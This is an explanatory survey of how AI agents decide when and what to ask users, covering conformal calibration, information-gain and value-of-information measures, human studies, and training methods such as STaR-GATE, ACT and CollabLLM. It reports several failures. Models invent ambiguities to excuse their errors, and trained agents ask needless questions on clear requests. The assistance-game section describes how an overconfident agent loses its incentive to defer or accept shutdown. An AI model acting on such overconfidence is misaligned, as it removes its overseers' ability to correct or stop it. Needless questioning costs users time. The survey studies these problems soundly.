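KnowNo's success guarantee also doesn't limit the number of questions. KnowNo keeps the average number of options as small as possible only if the model's probabilities are accurate. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E, whatever they contained. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still met the 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2. A question also doesn't necessarily mean that the instruction was vague, because a hard choice can leave several options above the cut-off too.

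The guarantee no longer holds in several situations:

- New scenarios differ from the calibration examples, for instance because the agent has moved to a different office with different kinds of files.
- The person gives a wrong answer.
- The text description leaves out or misidentifies an object.
- The robot chooses the right action but cannot carry it out.

Ren and colleagues saw the effect of such failures in an office kitchen, where a robot had to pick up, store or throw away items. With a target of 85%, it chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

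In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which were in its instructions. The target was for 75% of its plans to be right, and 76% were, compared with 41% when it could not ask for help. It asked at least once in 92% of trials, and at 58% of steps overall. A similar method without conformal calibration needed help at 72% of steps to produce equally good plans.

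*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) reports that having the model reason about its own uncertainty before applying conformal prediction reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the statistical guarantee.

Ren and colleagues took 1.5 to 4 hours to label 400 scenarios. A personal agent would need labels that reflect its user's wishes, but few users would review hundreds of example requests before using it.

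### From measured uncertainty to a question

Models can also report uncertainty when asked and still not act on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this using recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who could see a target pattern told an AI partner which pieces to place. Only the AI could see the 24 available pieces, many of which looked alike, so "the pink piece" might describe several of them.

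The researchers replayed the instructions to three models. Separately from the move, they asked each model to assign a probability to every piece, then calculated the entropy of these probabilities. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 55%, much closer to that accuracy than its internal probability, which averaged 97%.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to be more or less specific. Entropy rose from 1.29 nats for the most specific version to 2.77 nats for the vaguest, or from about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16. Errors rose from 0% to 77%. Adding similar-looking pieces raised errors from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly changed, because the model often moved most of its probability to a single wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones. An agent could likewise be confident in the wrong choice between two files named "Q3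 final".

The models asked for clarification more often when their measured uncertainty was higher, but the relationship was weak, and some models asked far more often than others. With pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7%, and GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, on 6.2%.

GPT-5's questions were at least partly well placed. It asked a question on 22.3% of the instructions where the AI in the original recording had chosen the wrong piece, and on 11.1% of those where that AI had chosen the right one. When the models read text descriptions of the pieces instead, GPT-5 asked more often, but its rate of asking did not clearly differ between the two groups of instructions.

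A simple rule based on entropy would not solve the problem. When the models did place a piece, entropy separated wrong choices from right ones with an AUROC of only 55% to 66%. Flagging every choice with entropy above the median would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also flag 41% to 48% of the right ones.

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether expressing uncertainty helps people catch mistakes. They showed 210 participants recorded moves and asked what they would do next. Only a comparison group could see the board, and the rest had to rely on the AI's message.

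| The AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed when entropy was high | 60% | 50% |

With the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The precise description helped because they could compare it with their instruction. Flagging some moves as doubtful helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to choose which ones, which a real agent could not do. When they chose by entropy instead, 13 of the 42 flagged moves were right. Participants accepted those 13 moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw only the description.

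## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

To decide whether to ask, an agent needs to consider how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question would bother the user, as well as how uncertain it is. Suppose an agent deleting old reports thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user wants the signed contracts deleted too, and a 0.3 probability that the user wants to keep them. A question carries a penalty of 1 for the user's time and annoyance. A mistake carries a penalty of 10, whether the agent deletes a contract the user needed or keeps one the user had promised a client to destroy. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 for deleting the contracts, 0.7 × 10 = 7 for keeping them, and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask.

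The table shows how the average losses change with the situation.

| Situation | Delete | Keep | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either mistake costs 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| The user can undo either mistake, so it costs 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Either mistake costs 10, and the user's answer is right 90% of the time | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| A wrong deletion costs 10, but keeping a file too long costs 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 1 |

The entropy is 0.88 bits in every row. In the second row, the agent should delete the contracts without asking. In the third, one answer in ten leads to a mistake with a loss of 10. This adds 1 to the expected loss from asking, but asking is still best. In the last row, the agent should leave the contracts where they are and tell the user that it did.

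### Information gain and the value of information

Two measures from statistics can score a question before the agent asks it. Let θ be what the user wants and y the user's answer to question q. The expected information gain is the average drop in entropy:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)]

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this measure to Lindley's 1956 work on choosing experiments. The measure counts how much the agent learns, in bits, regardless of how the agent uses that information.

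The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) measures how much better the agent would do if it knew θ before acting. If U(a, θ) is the value of action a to a user who wants θ, then:

EVPI = E_θ[max_a U(a, θ)] − max_a E_θ[U(a, θ)]

The first term is the average result with full knowledge, and the second is the best average result without it. In the first row of the table, the EVPI is 0 − (−3) = 3. In the second row, it is 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking a question. No question can be worth more than the EVPI, and most are worth less. If the user's answer is right only 90% of the time, following it loses 1 on average, so the answer is worth 3 − 1 = 2 before subtracting the penalty for asking.

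The two measures can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the agent could also ask, "Are you tidying up or freeing space?" Both motives are equally likely, so the answer provides 1 bit. But it wouldn't change which files should go, and the motive isn't evidence about the contracts, so this question is worth 0. The question about the contracts provides 0.88 bits but is worth 3. An agent that maximised information gain would ask about the motive.

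The measure by Hou and colleagues counts only information about the agent's next action, which rules out the question about motive. But it still doesn't account for the stakes, so it would rank a 1-bit doubt about the name of a backup folder above the doubt about the contracts.

### From ranking questions to writing them

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to clarification questions about help forum posts. For each candidate question, a neural network estimated how likely each answer was and how useful the post would be with that answer added. The method chose the question that gave the highest average usefulness, weighted by the likelihood of each answer. The candidates were questions people had asked about similar posts, so the method could not write new ones.

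Language models can write their own questions and predict the answers. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, combined this ability with information gain:

1. The model lists possible values of θ and discards any that conflict with the user's earlier answers.
2. It writes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, it predicts the answer under every remaining possibility and calculates the information gain.
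4. It asks the question with the highest gain, adds the answer to the history and repeats.

The third step uses an equivalent form of the formula:

EIG(q) = H(y) − E_θ[H(y | θ)]

This form is easier to calculate because the model needs probabilities only for a few answers, not for everything the user might want. The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict, and the second measures how hard it would be to predict for someone who knew θ. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a guessing game about a famous man. Asking whether he is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, while asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because knowing who he is barely helps the player predict the answer. The first term alone would give the two questions similar scores.

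They tested the method on 20 Questions, with 100 hidden targets in each of three categories. The table shows the share of targets GPT-4o identified by the end of the game.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Picked the best-looking candidate question itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| First term only | 88% | 64% | 49% |
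| Full information gain (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| The same, without discarding conflicting possibilities | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across six models, BED-LLM beat direct prompting by 37.4 percentage points on average. The last row shows how much the results depend on the first step. Models often proposed targets that earlier answers had ruled out, and a question that only distinguishes between such targets provides no useful information.

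Information gain suits 20 Questions unusually well because the only aim is to identify the target and all wrong guesses are equally bad. Choudhury and colleagues also used the method to learn simulated users' tastes in films from five multiple-choice questions. It produced better recommendations than direct prompting, but using the first term alone brought no improvement. The second term matters more for questions about taste because the answers are often hard to predict, even for someone who knows the person well.

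### Battleship: informative questions that barely helped

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied Collaborative Battleship, a game in which a Captain must decide when to ask and what to ask while looking for ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a question of a Spotter, who can see the whole board but can only answer yes or no. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions.

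The researchers' method generates many boards that fit what the Captain knows, translates each candidate question into a short program, and runs it on those boards to find the probability p of a "yes". It also allows for a probability ε that the answer is wrong:

EIG(q) = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

Here H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. With ε = 0.1, even a question that splits the boards evenly provides only 0.53 bits. For the question about the contracts, a 10% error rate reduces the information gain by almost half, from 0.88 bits to 0.46, and the value of the answer by a third, from 3 to 2.

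Choosing questions this way almost eliminated redundant ones. For Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak model, the share of questions that could reveal nothing new fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. Yet this model and GPT-4o improved their F1 scores at hitting ships by only 0.021 to 0.026, probably because they could not turn the answers into good shots. EVPI assumes that the agent picks the best action once it knows the answer, and an agent that doesn't gets less from every question.

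The full method also picks the shot most likely to hit, and it uses a simple rule for when to ask. The Captain asks if

γ × (chance of a hit after the answer) > chance of a hit now

where γ is 0.95 and slightly favours acting sooner. If the best shot has a 50% chance now and would have a 60% chance after the answer, the left side is 57% and the Captain asks. At 52%, it would be 49.4% and the Captain fires. This rule compares results instead of bits, so it is close to the value of information.

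With all three parts, Llama-4-Scout's F1 score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, above GPT-5's 0.72, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. It beat the 42 human players in 82% of comparisons on the same boards. The stronger players, humans and GPT-5, asked about eight questions per game, while the weaker models on their own asked at least 14 and tended to ask them all at the start.

These results depend on a program that can list possible boards and check them exactly. Nobody has such a program for what a user might want done with a shared folder. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that a more general agent would have to learn its own model of the possibilities.

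### How people decide whether to ask

People also take uncertainty and cost into account. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, list only cocktails or only soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had four or eight drinks, and the customer's preference was either very uncertain or almost certain.

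With eight drinks, participants asked more often when the preference was uncertain. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they more often listed all the drinks instead. They skipped the question when a safe answer took little effort, like the agent that leaves the contracts in place.

The researchers' model bases the probability of asking on expected regret, which is another name for EVPI:

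P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp[−τ(regret − c)])

Fitting the model to the participants' choices gave a threshold c = 0.18 and a steepness τ = 3.6. On a scale where a perfectly suited answer is worth 1, the fitted penalty for giving a full list was 0.32 with eight drinks and 0.11 with four. When the preference is open, the full list is the best direct answer, so its penalty is also the regret. The formula then gives about a 62% chance of asking with eight drinks and 44% with four. Versions of the model that ignored either penalties or uncertainty fitted worse.

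In a second experiment, 120 participants imagined following instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Some mistakes were trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, and some were serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask a clarifying question. Having more than one option raised this rating by about 20 points, but having three rather than two did not raise it further. Higher stakes raised it by only about 4.5 points.

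Stakes therefore mattered less than the theory suggests, although participants only imagined the damage. Neither experiment varied the burden of asking, so they show little about how people weigh an interruption against its benefit. These limits make human behaviour an uncertain guide for setting the threshold at which an agent asks.

### Asking the user or checking the environment

An agent with tools can often look up missing information instead of asking the user for it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent asked for a ticket number that it could have found in the booking system. Another checked the available flights but booked the wrong one because it never asked what the customer meant by "later".

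To see how common each kind of doubt is, Li and colleagues classified 19,022 uncertain steps from agents' attempts at τ-bench's customer service tasks. GPT-5.5 proposed the labels and the researchers corrected them. The agent could find the missing information in records, company rules or the earlier conversation in 89.1% of cases, and only the user could supply it in the other 10.9%. These shares would differ for a vaguer task, such as designing a poster, because much of the work in τ-bench is finding and changing orders. They also count every step equally, although one missed preference can ruin a whole booking.

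Their system, PROUR, samples five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates which action the agent would take under each. It splits the uncertainty about that action between and within interpretations, as Hou and colleagues did for answers, and then follows three rules in order:

1. If the disagreement between interpretations is above 0.25, ask the user.
2. Otherwise, if the uncertainty within interpretations is above 0.20, check the environment.
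3. Otherwise, act.

The agent might delete the contracts in the folder under one reading of the request and keep them under another, so it asks the user which is meant. If it should keep signed files under every reading but can't tell whether a file is signed, it opens the file to check.

The table gives average results for retail and airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B as both the agent and the simulated customer. The questions and checks came from a small model that Li and colleagues trained to write them.

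| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No separate questions or checks | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can only ask the user | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Can only check the environment | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| A prompted model chooses between them | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

PROUR averaged 2.2 questions and 4.8 checks per task. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%. The differences between versions are less certain because the test had only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. On the airline tasks, checking alone did about as well as the full system (30.0% versus 29.3%).

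PROUR asks the user before looking things up, because what to look up may depend on the goal. But looking first usually requires nothing from the user and can make a question unnecessary. For example, if the folder contains no signed contracts, the agent has no reason to ask about them. PROUR also needs about 30 model calls to measure its uncertainty at each decision, and its thresholds don't depend on the stakes, so it requires no more certainty to cancel a booking than to search for one.

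### When the answer would not help

If an agent is still uncertain after asking and looking, it may do best to say that it doesn't know. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between asking for clarification, declining to answer and answering, using 1,832 questions from AmbigQA. The models had no search tool, so they relied on memory. By default, they asked for clarification or declined to answer only 3% of the time.

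The researchers also replaced the ambiguous questions with precise versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-8B mostly lacked the facts, so knowing what the user meant hardly helped. Clarification therefore helps a more capable agent more, even when the request is equally vague.

In Belief-Augmented Generation, the model first writes ten answers to the question, then reads them all and decides what to do. If the answers address different interpretations of the question, it should ask a clarifying question. If they contradict each other on the facts, it should decline to answer, and if they mostly agree, it should answer. After a clarification, the model can repeat the process and still decline.

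With this method, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 40.1% to between 59% and 64%, depending on the prompt. With the same instructions but without the ten answers, it was 42.8%. These figures count only the questions a model answered. For the Qwen3 models, most of the gain came from declining hard questions, so the increase does not mean users got that many more right answers.

The models did much worse at telling ambiguity from ignorance. About 58.5% of all the questions were ambiguous, and usually only 55% to 64% of the questions on which the models asked for clarification were. Some models invented an ambiguity to explain their own errors. For example, when their ten answers named different actors for the same role, they treated the film as having several versions and asked which one the user meant, which the user can't usefully answer.

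### Planning several questions ahead

Under the rules so far, the agent evaluates one question at a time, which can make it stop asking too early. Suppose it may delete the contracts only if the client has copies and no lawsuit is pending, and only the user knows whether these conditions hold. Each holds with a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. A wrong deletion causes a loss of 10, and keeping the contracts unnecessarily causes a loss of 2. If the agent doesn't ask, it should keep them, for an average loss of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

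One answer can't change that decision. Even if the agent learns that the client has copies, deleting would lose 5 on average, while keeping would lose only 1. Each question alone therefore has no value, and an agent that looks only one step ahead never asks. But both answers together would remove the whole loss of 0.5. If each question adds a loss of 0.1 and the agent asks the second only after a favourable first answer, asking adds an average loss of 0.15.

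A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent such plans. In a POMDP, the agent makes a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world, which it has to infer from observations. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He et al., 2026) models whole conversations this way. The hidden state contains the task the user really wants and how much of it the user has worked out or revealed so far. The agent observes only the conversation. On each turn it writes a message, such as a question, or commits to a task.

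The researchers tested 14 models on shopping, professional work and computer tasks, with a simulated user who started with a request as vague as "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the model ranked 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread. At the end it received the reward

R = 1.5r − 0.02T

where T is the number of turns and r is 1 if the right task is ranked first and 0 if it is last. Moving the right task up one place is worth 1.5/14, or about 0.11, so an extra turn pays off if it moves the task up by about a fifth of a place on average.

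The right task ranked first only 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computer tasks. GPT-5.4 usually committed within about two turns. In shopping, it earned slightly more reward than Qwen3.5-27B (0.71 versus 0.68), although it ranked the right product first much less often (13% versus 32%). A near miss earns nearly the full reward, which may be reasonable for buying headphones but would be a poor choice for deleting contracts.

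Dai and colleagues also had people play the agent in 50 shopping conversations, with a less vague simulated user. The people chose the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, but there were only five products, so the difference could be due to chance. When the models guessed from the people's conversations instead, their median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could evidently use good answers but had failed to get them, which is the reverse of the problem in Battleship.

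### Assistance games: why an unsure agent gains by deferring

The user in these formulations only answers questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) instead treats the person as a second player in what researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the agent share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent learns about it from what the person does, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the agent.

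The same researchers used this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) to study whether an agent would let a person stop it. The agent can act, switch itself off, or leave the decision to the person. Let U be the value of the action to the person, compared with doing nothing. If the person always decides correctly, the agent's gain from deferring is:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is never negative. It is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad, and zero when the agent is certain of the user's goal. In the first row of the opening table, deleting the contracts is worth 10 more than keeping them with probability 0.7 and 10 less with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 4 on average and deferring is worth 7. The gain of 3 is the EVPI calculated earlier, so the argument for accepting oversight again rests on the value of information.

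The user may also make mistakes. If the user decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 10e, which is more than the 4 from acting only if e is below 0.3. The user also needs to understand the proposal. If the user accepted about 79% of proposals whether they were right or wrong, much like participants in the study by Poelitz and colleagues, deferring on the contracts would be worth only about 3.2.

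The main objection is that the agent makes this comparison using its own model of the person, which may be wrong. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the user wanting the deletion when 0.7 would be justified, and expects the user to err 5% of the time. Acting then seems to be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it deletes the contracts. With the justified probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which errors in the agent's model of the reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The problem is worse if the possibilities the agent considers don't include what the user wants, because then no answer can lead it to the right one.

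One reply is to calibrate the agent's uncertainty on past requests, as KnowNo does, though this again requires new requests to resemble the old ones. Another is to have the agent look for signs that its model is wrong, which Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) explored in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* They suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. An agent that expects the user to reject 1% of its proposals and sees 30% rejected has good reason to doubt its model, but it will see those rejections only if it defers often enough at the start.

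Carey suggests looking for safeguards that need fewer assumptions, such as one small, verified component instead of a correct model of everything the person values. For the shared folder, this could be a fixed rule that the agent must confirm every permanent deletion with the user, however confident it is. The user would have to answer some needless questions, and the rule would protect only against the kinds of harm its designers had thought of.

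## Training agents to ask

A fixed rule can make an agent confirm every permanent deletion, but for most requests the agent must judge whether a question is worthwhile. Ordinary training gives language models little practice at this. Developers usually finish a chat model with preference training, in which people compare two replies to the same conversation and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Suppose one reply to "delete the old reports" says that the agent has deleted everything from before 2023, and another asks whether signed contracts count as reports. The first reply looks finished, while the benefit of the second would appear only in a later turn that the raters never see.

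Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, conjecture that this is why chatbots tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. Earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues gives the conjecture some support. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite that work as finding that models ask fewer follow-up questions after preference training. Other stages of training may also contribute. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, point out that learning to predict or imitate text doesn't directly teach a model to resolve ambiguity either.

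### Rating a question after the user has answered it

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to postpone the rating by one exchange:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Several users answer each question according to what they meant by the request.
3. The model reads each user's answer and gives a final response.
4. Every candidate from the first step gets a score, the share of users who end up with the right response. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

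Suppose ten people ask an agent to delete the old reports, and seven of them want the signed contracts deleted too. Deleting everything satisfies seven and scores 0.7. Asking about the contracts can satisfy all ten and score 1.0, so the agent learns to ask. If all ten wanted the same thing and the agent guessed it, both approaches would score 1.0 and the agent would learn to act without asking. It would also learn to act without asking if it recognised signatures so badly that, even after asking, it got only seven of the ten folders right. The score therefore depends on whether the agent can use the answer, as well as on whether the request is ambiguous.

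The experiments used factual questions with short answers. Models first learned to imitate about 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4 and were then trained with DPO. A language model simulated the users. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. These scores measure how well the final answers match the ones that different users expected.

| Training | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-7B |
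|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitating GPT-4's questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with questions rated as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with questions rated after the user's answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, rated after the user's answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ratings of single replies came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. They helped one model noticeably and the other two hardly at all, while waiting for the user's answer helped all three. This shows that single replies are a poor basis for choosing between questions. It doesn't directly show that such ratings make models ask less often, because the comparison included no direct answers.

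The largest gains are also partly artificial. On questions with only one meaning, Llama2's score rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it always asked first, although there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. But the simulated user had access to the intended answer, and the researchers removed only replies that stated it outright, so the remaining replies could still contain hints. A person who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints. In the last row, which is closer to ordinary use, the models asked on 56% to 61% of questions and scored three to four points higher than when they answered directly.

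### STaR-GATE: keeping the questions that reveal preferences

Many requests have no single right answer, because a good reply depends on who is asking. STaR-GATE trains a model to draw out what matters about the user. Andukuri and colleagues combined 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with 110 invented personas. For each of 25,500 combinations, GPT-4 read the persona and wrote the answer that would suit this person best. The learner, Mistral-7B, saw only the request. It then went through three rounds of the following steps:

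1. The learner holds ten conversations of up to three turns with a simulated user who has the persona.
2. The original model calculates how probable the preferred answer is after each conversation.
3. The best of the ten conversations becomes training data.
4. The original model trains on the learner's questions in that conversation and on the answer the learner gave at the end.

The third step selects

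s* = argmax_s log p₀(g | t, s)

where p₀ is the original model, t the request, s the conversation and g the preferred answer. If the preferred answer leaves signed contracts alone, a conversation in which the user says "keep anything signed" makes that answer more probable. A question that brings out this rule is therefore likely to survive the selection.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons. Much of this gain came from better use of what the user said. When the original model wrote final answers from the trained model's conversations, they beat the answers it wrote from its own conversations in at most 57% of comparisons, and this advantage disappeared by the third round.

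The choice of training text strongly affected the results. A model trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking, so its win rate fell. A model trained on GPT-4's preferred answers started to invent details about users, because those answers drew on parts of the persona that the conversation hadn't revealed. Training on the model's own answers avoided both problems.

With a different model as the simulated user, the best win rate was 65% or 62%, so some of the skill was specific to the simulated user used in training. GPT-4 wrote the personas and the preferred answers and judged the results, and no people took part. STaR-GATE also doesn't teach a model whether to ask. The researchers set the length of each conversation at random, and the objective doesn't penalize questions the user would find tiresome.

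### Learning to Clarify: contrasting a question with a guess

Chen and colleagues address the choice between asking and answering directly. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts from conversations in which a label on each turn says whether the assistant should ask or answer:

1. The assistant's actual reply becomes the winner of a pair. Another model, Gemini Ultra, writes a loser that does the opposite, for example a guess where the assistant asked.
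2. During training, the learner writes its own reply to the same turn. If it asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, its reply becomes the new loser.
3. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the learner gives an answer. A good answer makes the learner's conversation the new winner, and a bad one makes it the new loser.
4. DPO makes the winner more probable relative to the loser.

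The loss in the last step is

L = −log σ( β log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log[π(l) / π₀(l)] )

Here w and l are the winner and the loser, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, β sets the scale and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the loser to the winner. Because the two replies in a starting pair differ in whether they ask, the model learns mainly about that choice rather than style.

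The method needs few examples. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial reports. The score for choosing whether to ask or answer averages the two actions with equal weight, even though asking is rarer. The other score measures the quality of answers that followed a clarifying question.

| Training | Choice, 50 conversations | Answers after a question, 50 conversations | Choice, 250 conversations | Answers after a question, 250 conversations |
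|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the assistant | 69.0 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| DPO, with a stronger model's replies as winners | 59.4 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 62.0 |

With 50 training conversations ACT was far ahead, but with 250 it led by only two to three points in choosing whether to ask. Assigning the actions in each pair at random lowered ACT's score on this choice from 82.2 to 63.2. Leaving out the simulated continuation hardly changed that score (81.4) but lowered the quality of answers after a clarifying question from 57.2 to 50.1. The model therefore learned when to ask from the contrast between actions, and how to use the reply from the simulated conversations.

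The other two tests were less favourable to ACT. Abg-CoQA consists of conversations about a text, with an occasional ambiguous question. After training on 250 conversations, a model using ordinary DPO chose the right action 88.0% of the time, about what it would have scored by always answering. ACT scored 86.2% and was only slightly better when answering and asking counted equally (53.3 versus 46.8). On requests to search a database, a model trained simply to imitate 100 conversations already chose correctly 97.2% of the time. The researchers had created the ambiguous requests by altering clear ones, and the alterations may have been easy to spot.

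ACT also requires someone to label which turns need a question. Chen and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because they treat the labels as objective. Two users may disagree about whether "delete the old reports" is clear, but the label records only one judgment.

### CollabLLM: estimating the effect on the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea of future turns to longer tasks and to replies of any kind, including suggestions and partial drafts. The reward for a message m is the average quality of the conversations that could follow it:

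MR(m) = E[ R(whole conversation) | conversation so far, m ]

A language model plays the user and continues the conversation a few times from each candidate message. The quality of a conversation has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The task score might be the share of tests that a program passes. The middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Another language model grades engagement from 0 to 1.

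In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed the user also wanted to remove punctuation and common words. A reward for helpfulness scored this complete-looking reply above one that first asked about the details. A reward for correct code gave both replies zero, because the first program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. Simulating the next two turns gave the clarifying question a much higher reward, because it led to a working program.

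Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model before training and with a version prompted to ask questions. The table shows the results with simulated users. Document quality is measured by overlap with a target article.

| Measure | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document quality | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
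| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, averaged over the three tasks | 37 | 47 | 68 |

The work itself improved by two to four points over prompting. Interactivity improved most, but a language model graded it in the test, and a similar grade was part of the reward. Rewarding engagement can also encourage unnecessary questions. The length penalty discourages them only until it reaches its cap, after a certain number of tokens.

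On Abg-CoQA, a dataset it was not trained on, the version of CollabLLM trained on programming asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. It also asked for clarification on 27.7% of clear questions, compared with 9.6%. CollabLLM scores higher when accuracy on the two groups is averaged. But if 100 of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, it would ask for clarification on 37 more ambiguous questions and 163 more clear ones than the original model.

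#### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model. Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%.

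People also finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% faster than with the assistant prompted to ask questions. By these figures, adding the prompt made the work about 6% slower. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user had a milder complaint about having to repeat information.

This is much better evidence than a simulated user can provide, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. CollabLLM also made suggestions and worked through one part of a text at a time, and either could have raised the ratings. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so impatient ones couldn't stop early. They also chose their topics from a list and may have cared less about the result than someone writing a real application.

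### Setting the price of a question

The simplest way to include the user's time in reinforcement learning is to subtract a fixed charge for each question:

R = S − c × n

S is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, n is the number of questions, and c is the penalty per question. When one useful question is available, the agent increases its expected reward by asking if the answer raises its chance of success by more than c, so the reward implements the value-of-information rule.

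Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, of which 60 are clear, 30 are doubtful and 10 are vague. If it guesses what the user wants, it would be right 97% of the time on the clear requests, 70% on the doubtful ones and 40% on the vague ones. If it asks first, it would succeed 99% of the time on all three kinds. The table shows what an agent would do if it had learned each reward perfectly.

| Charge per question | Where it asks | Questions | Tasks completed |
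|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Every request | 100 | 99.0 |
| 0.10 | Doubtful and vague requests | 40 | 97.8 |
| 0.40 | Vague requests only | 10 | 89.1 |
| 0.70 | Nowhere | 0 | 83.2 |

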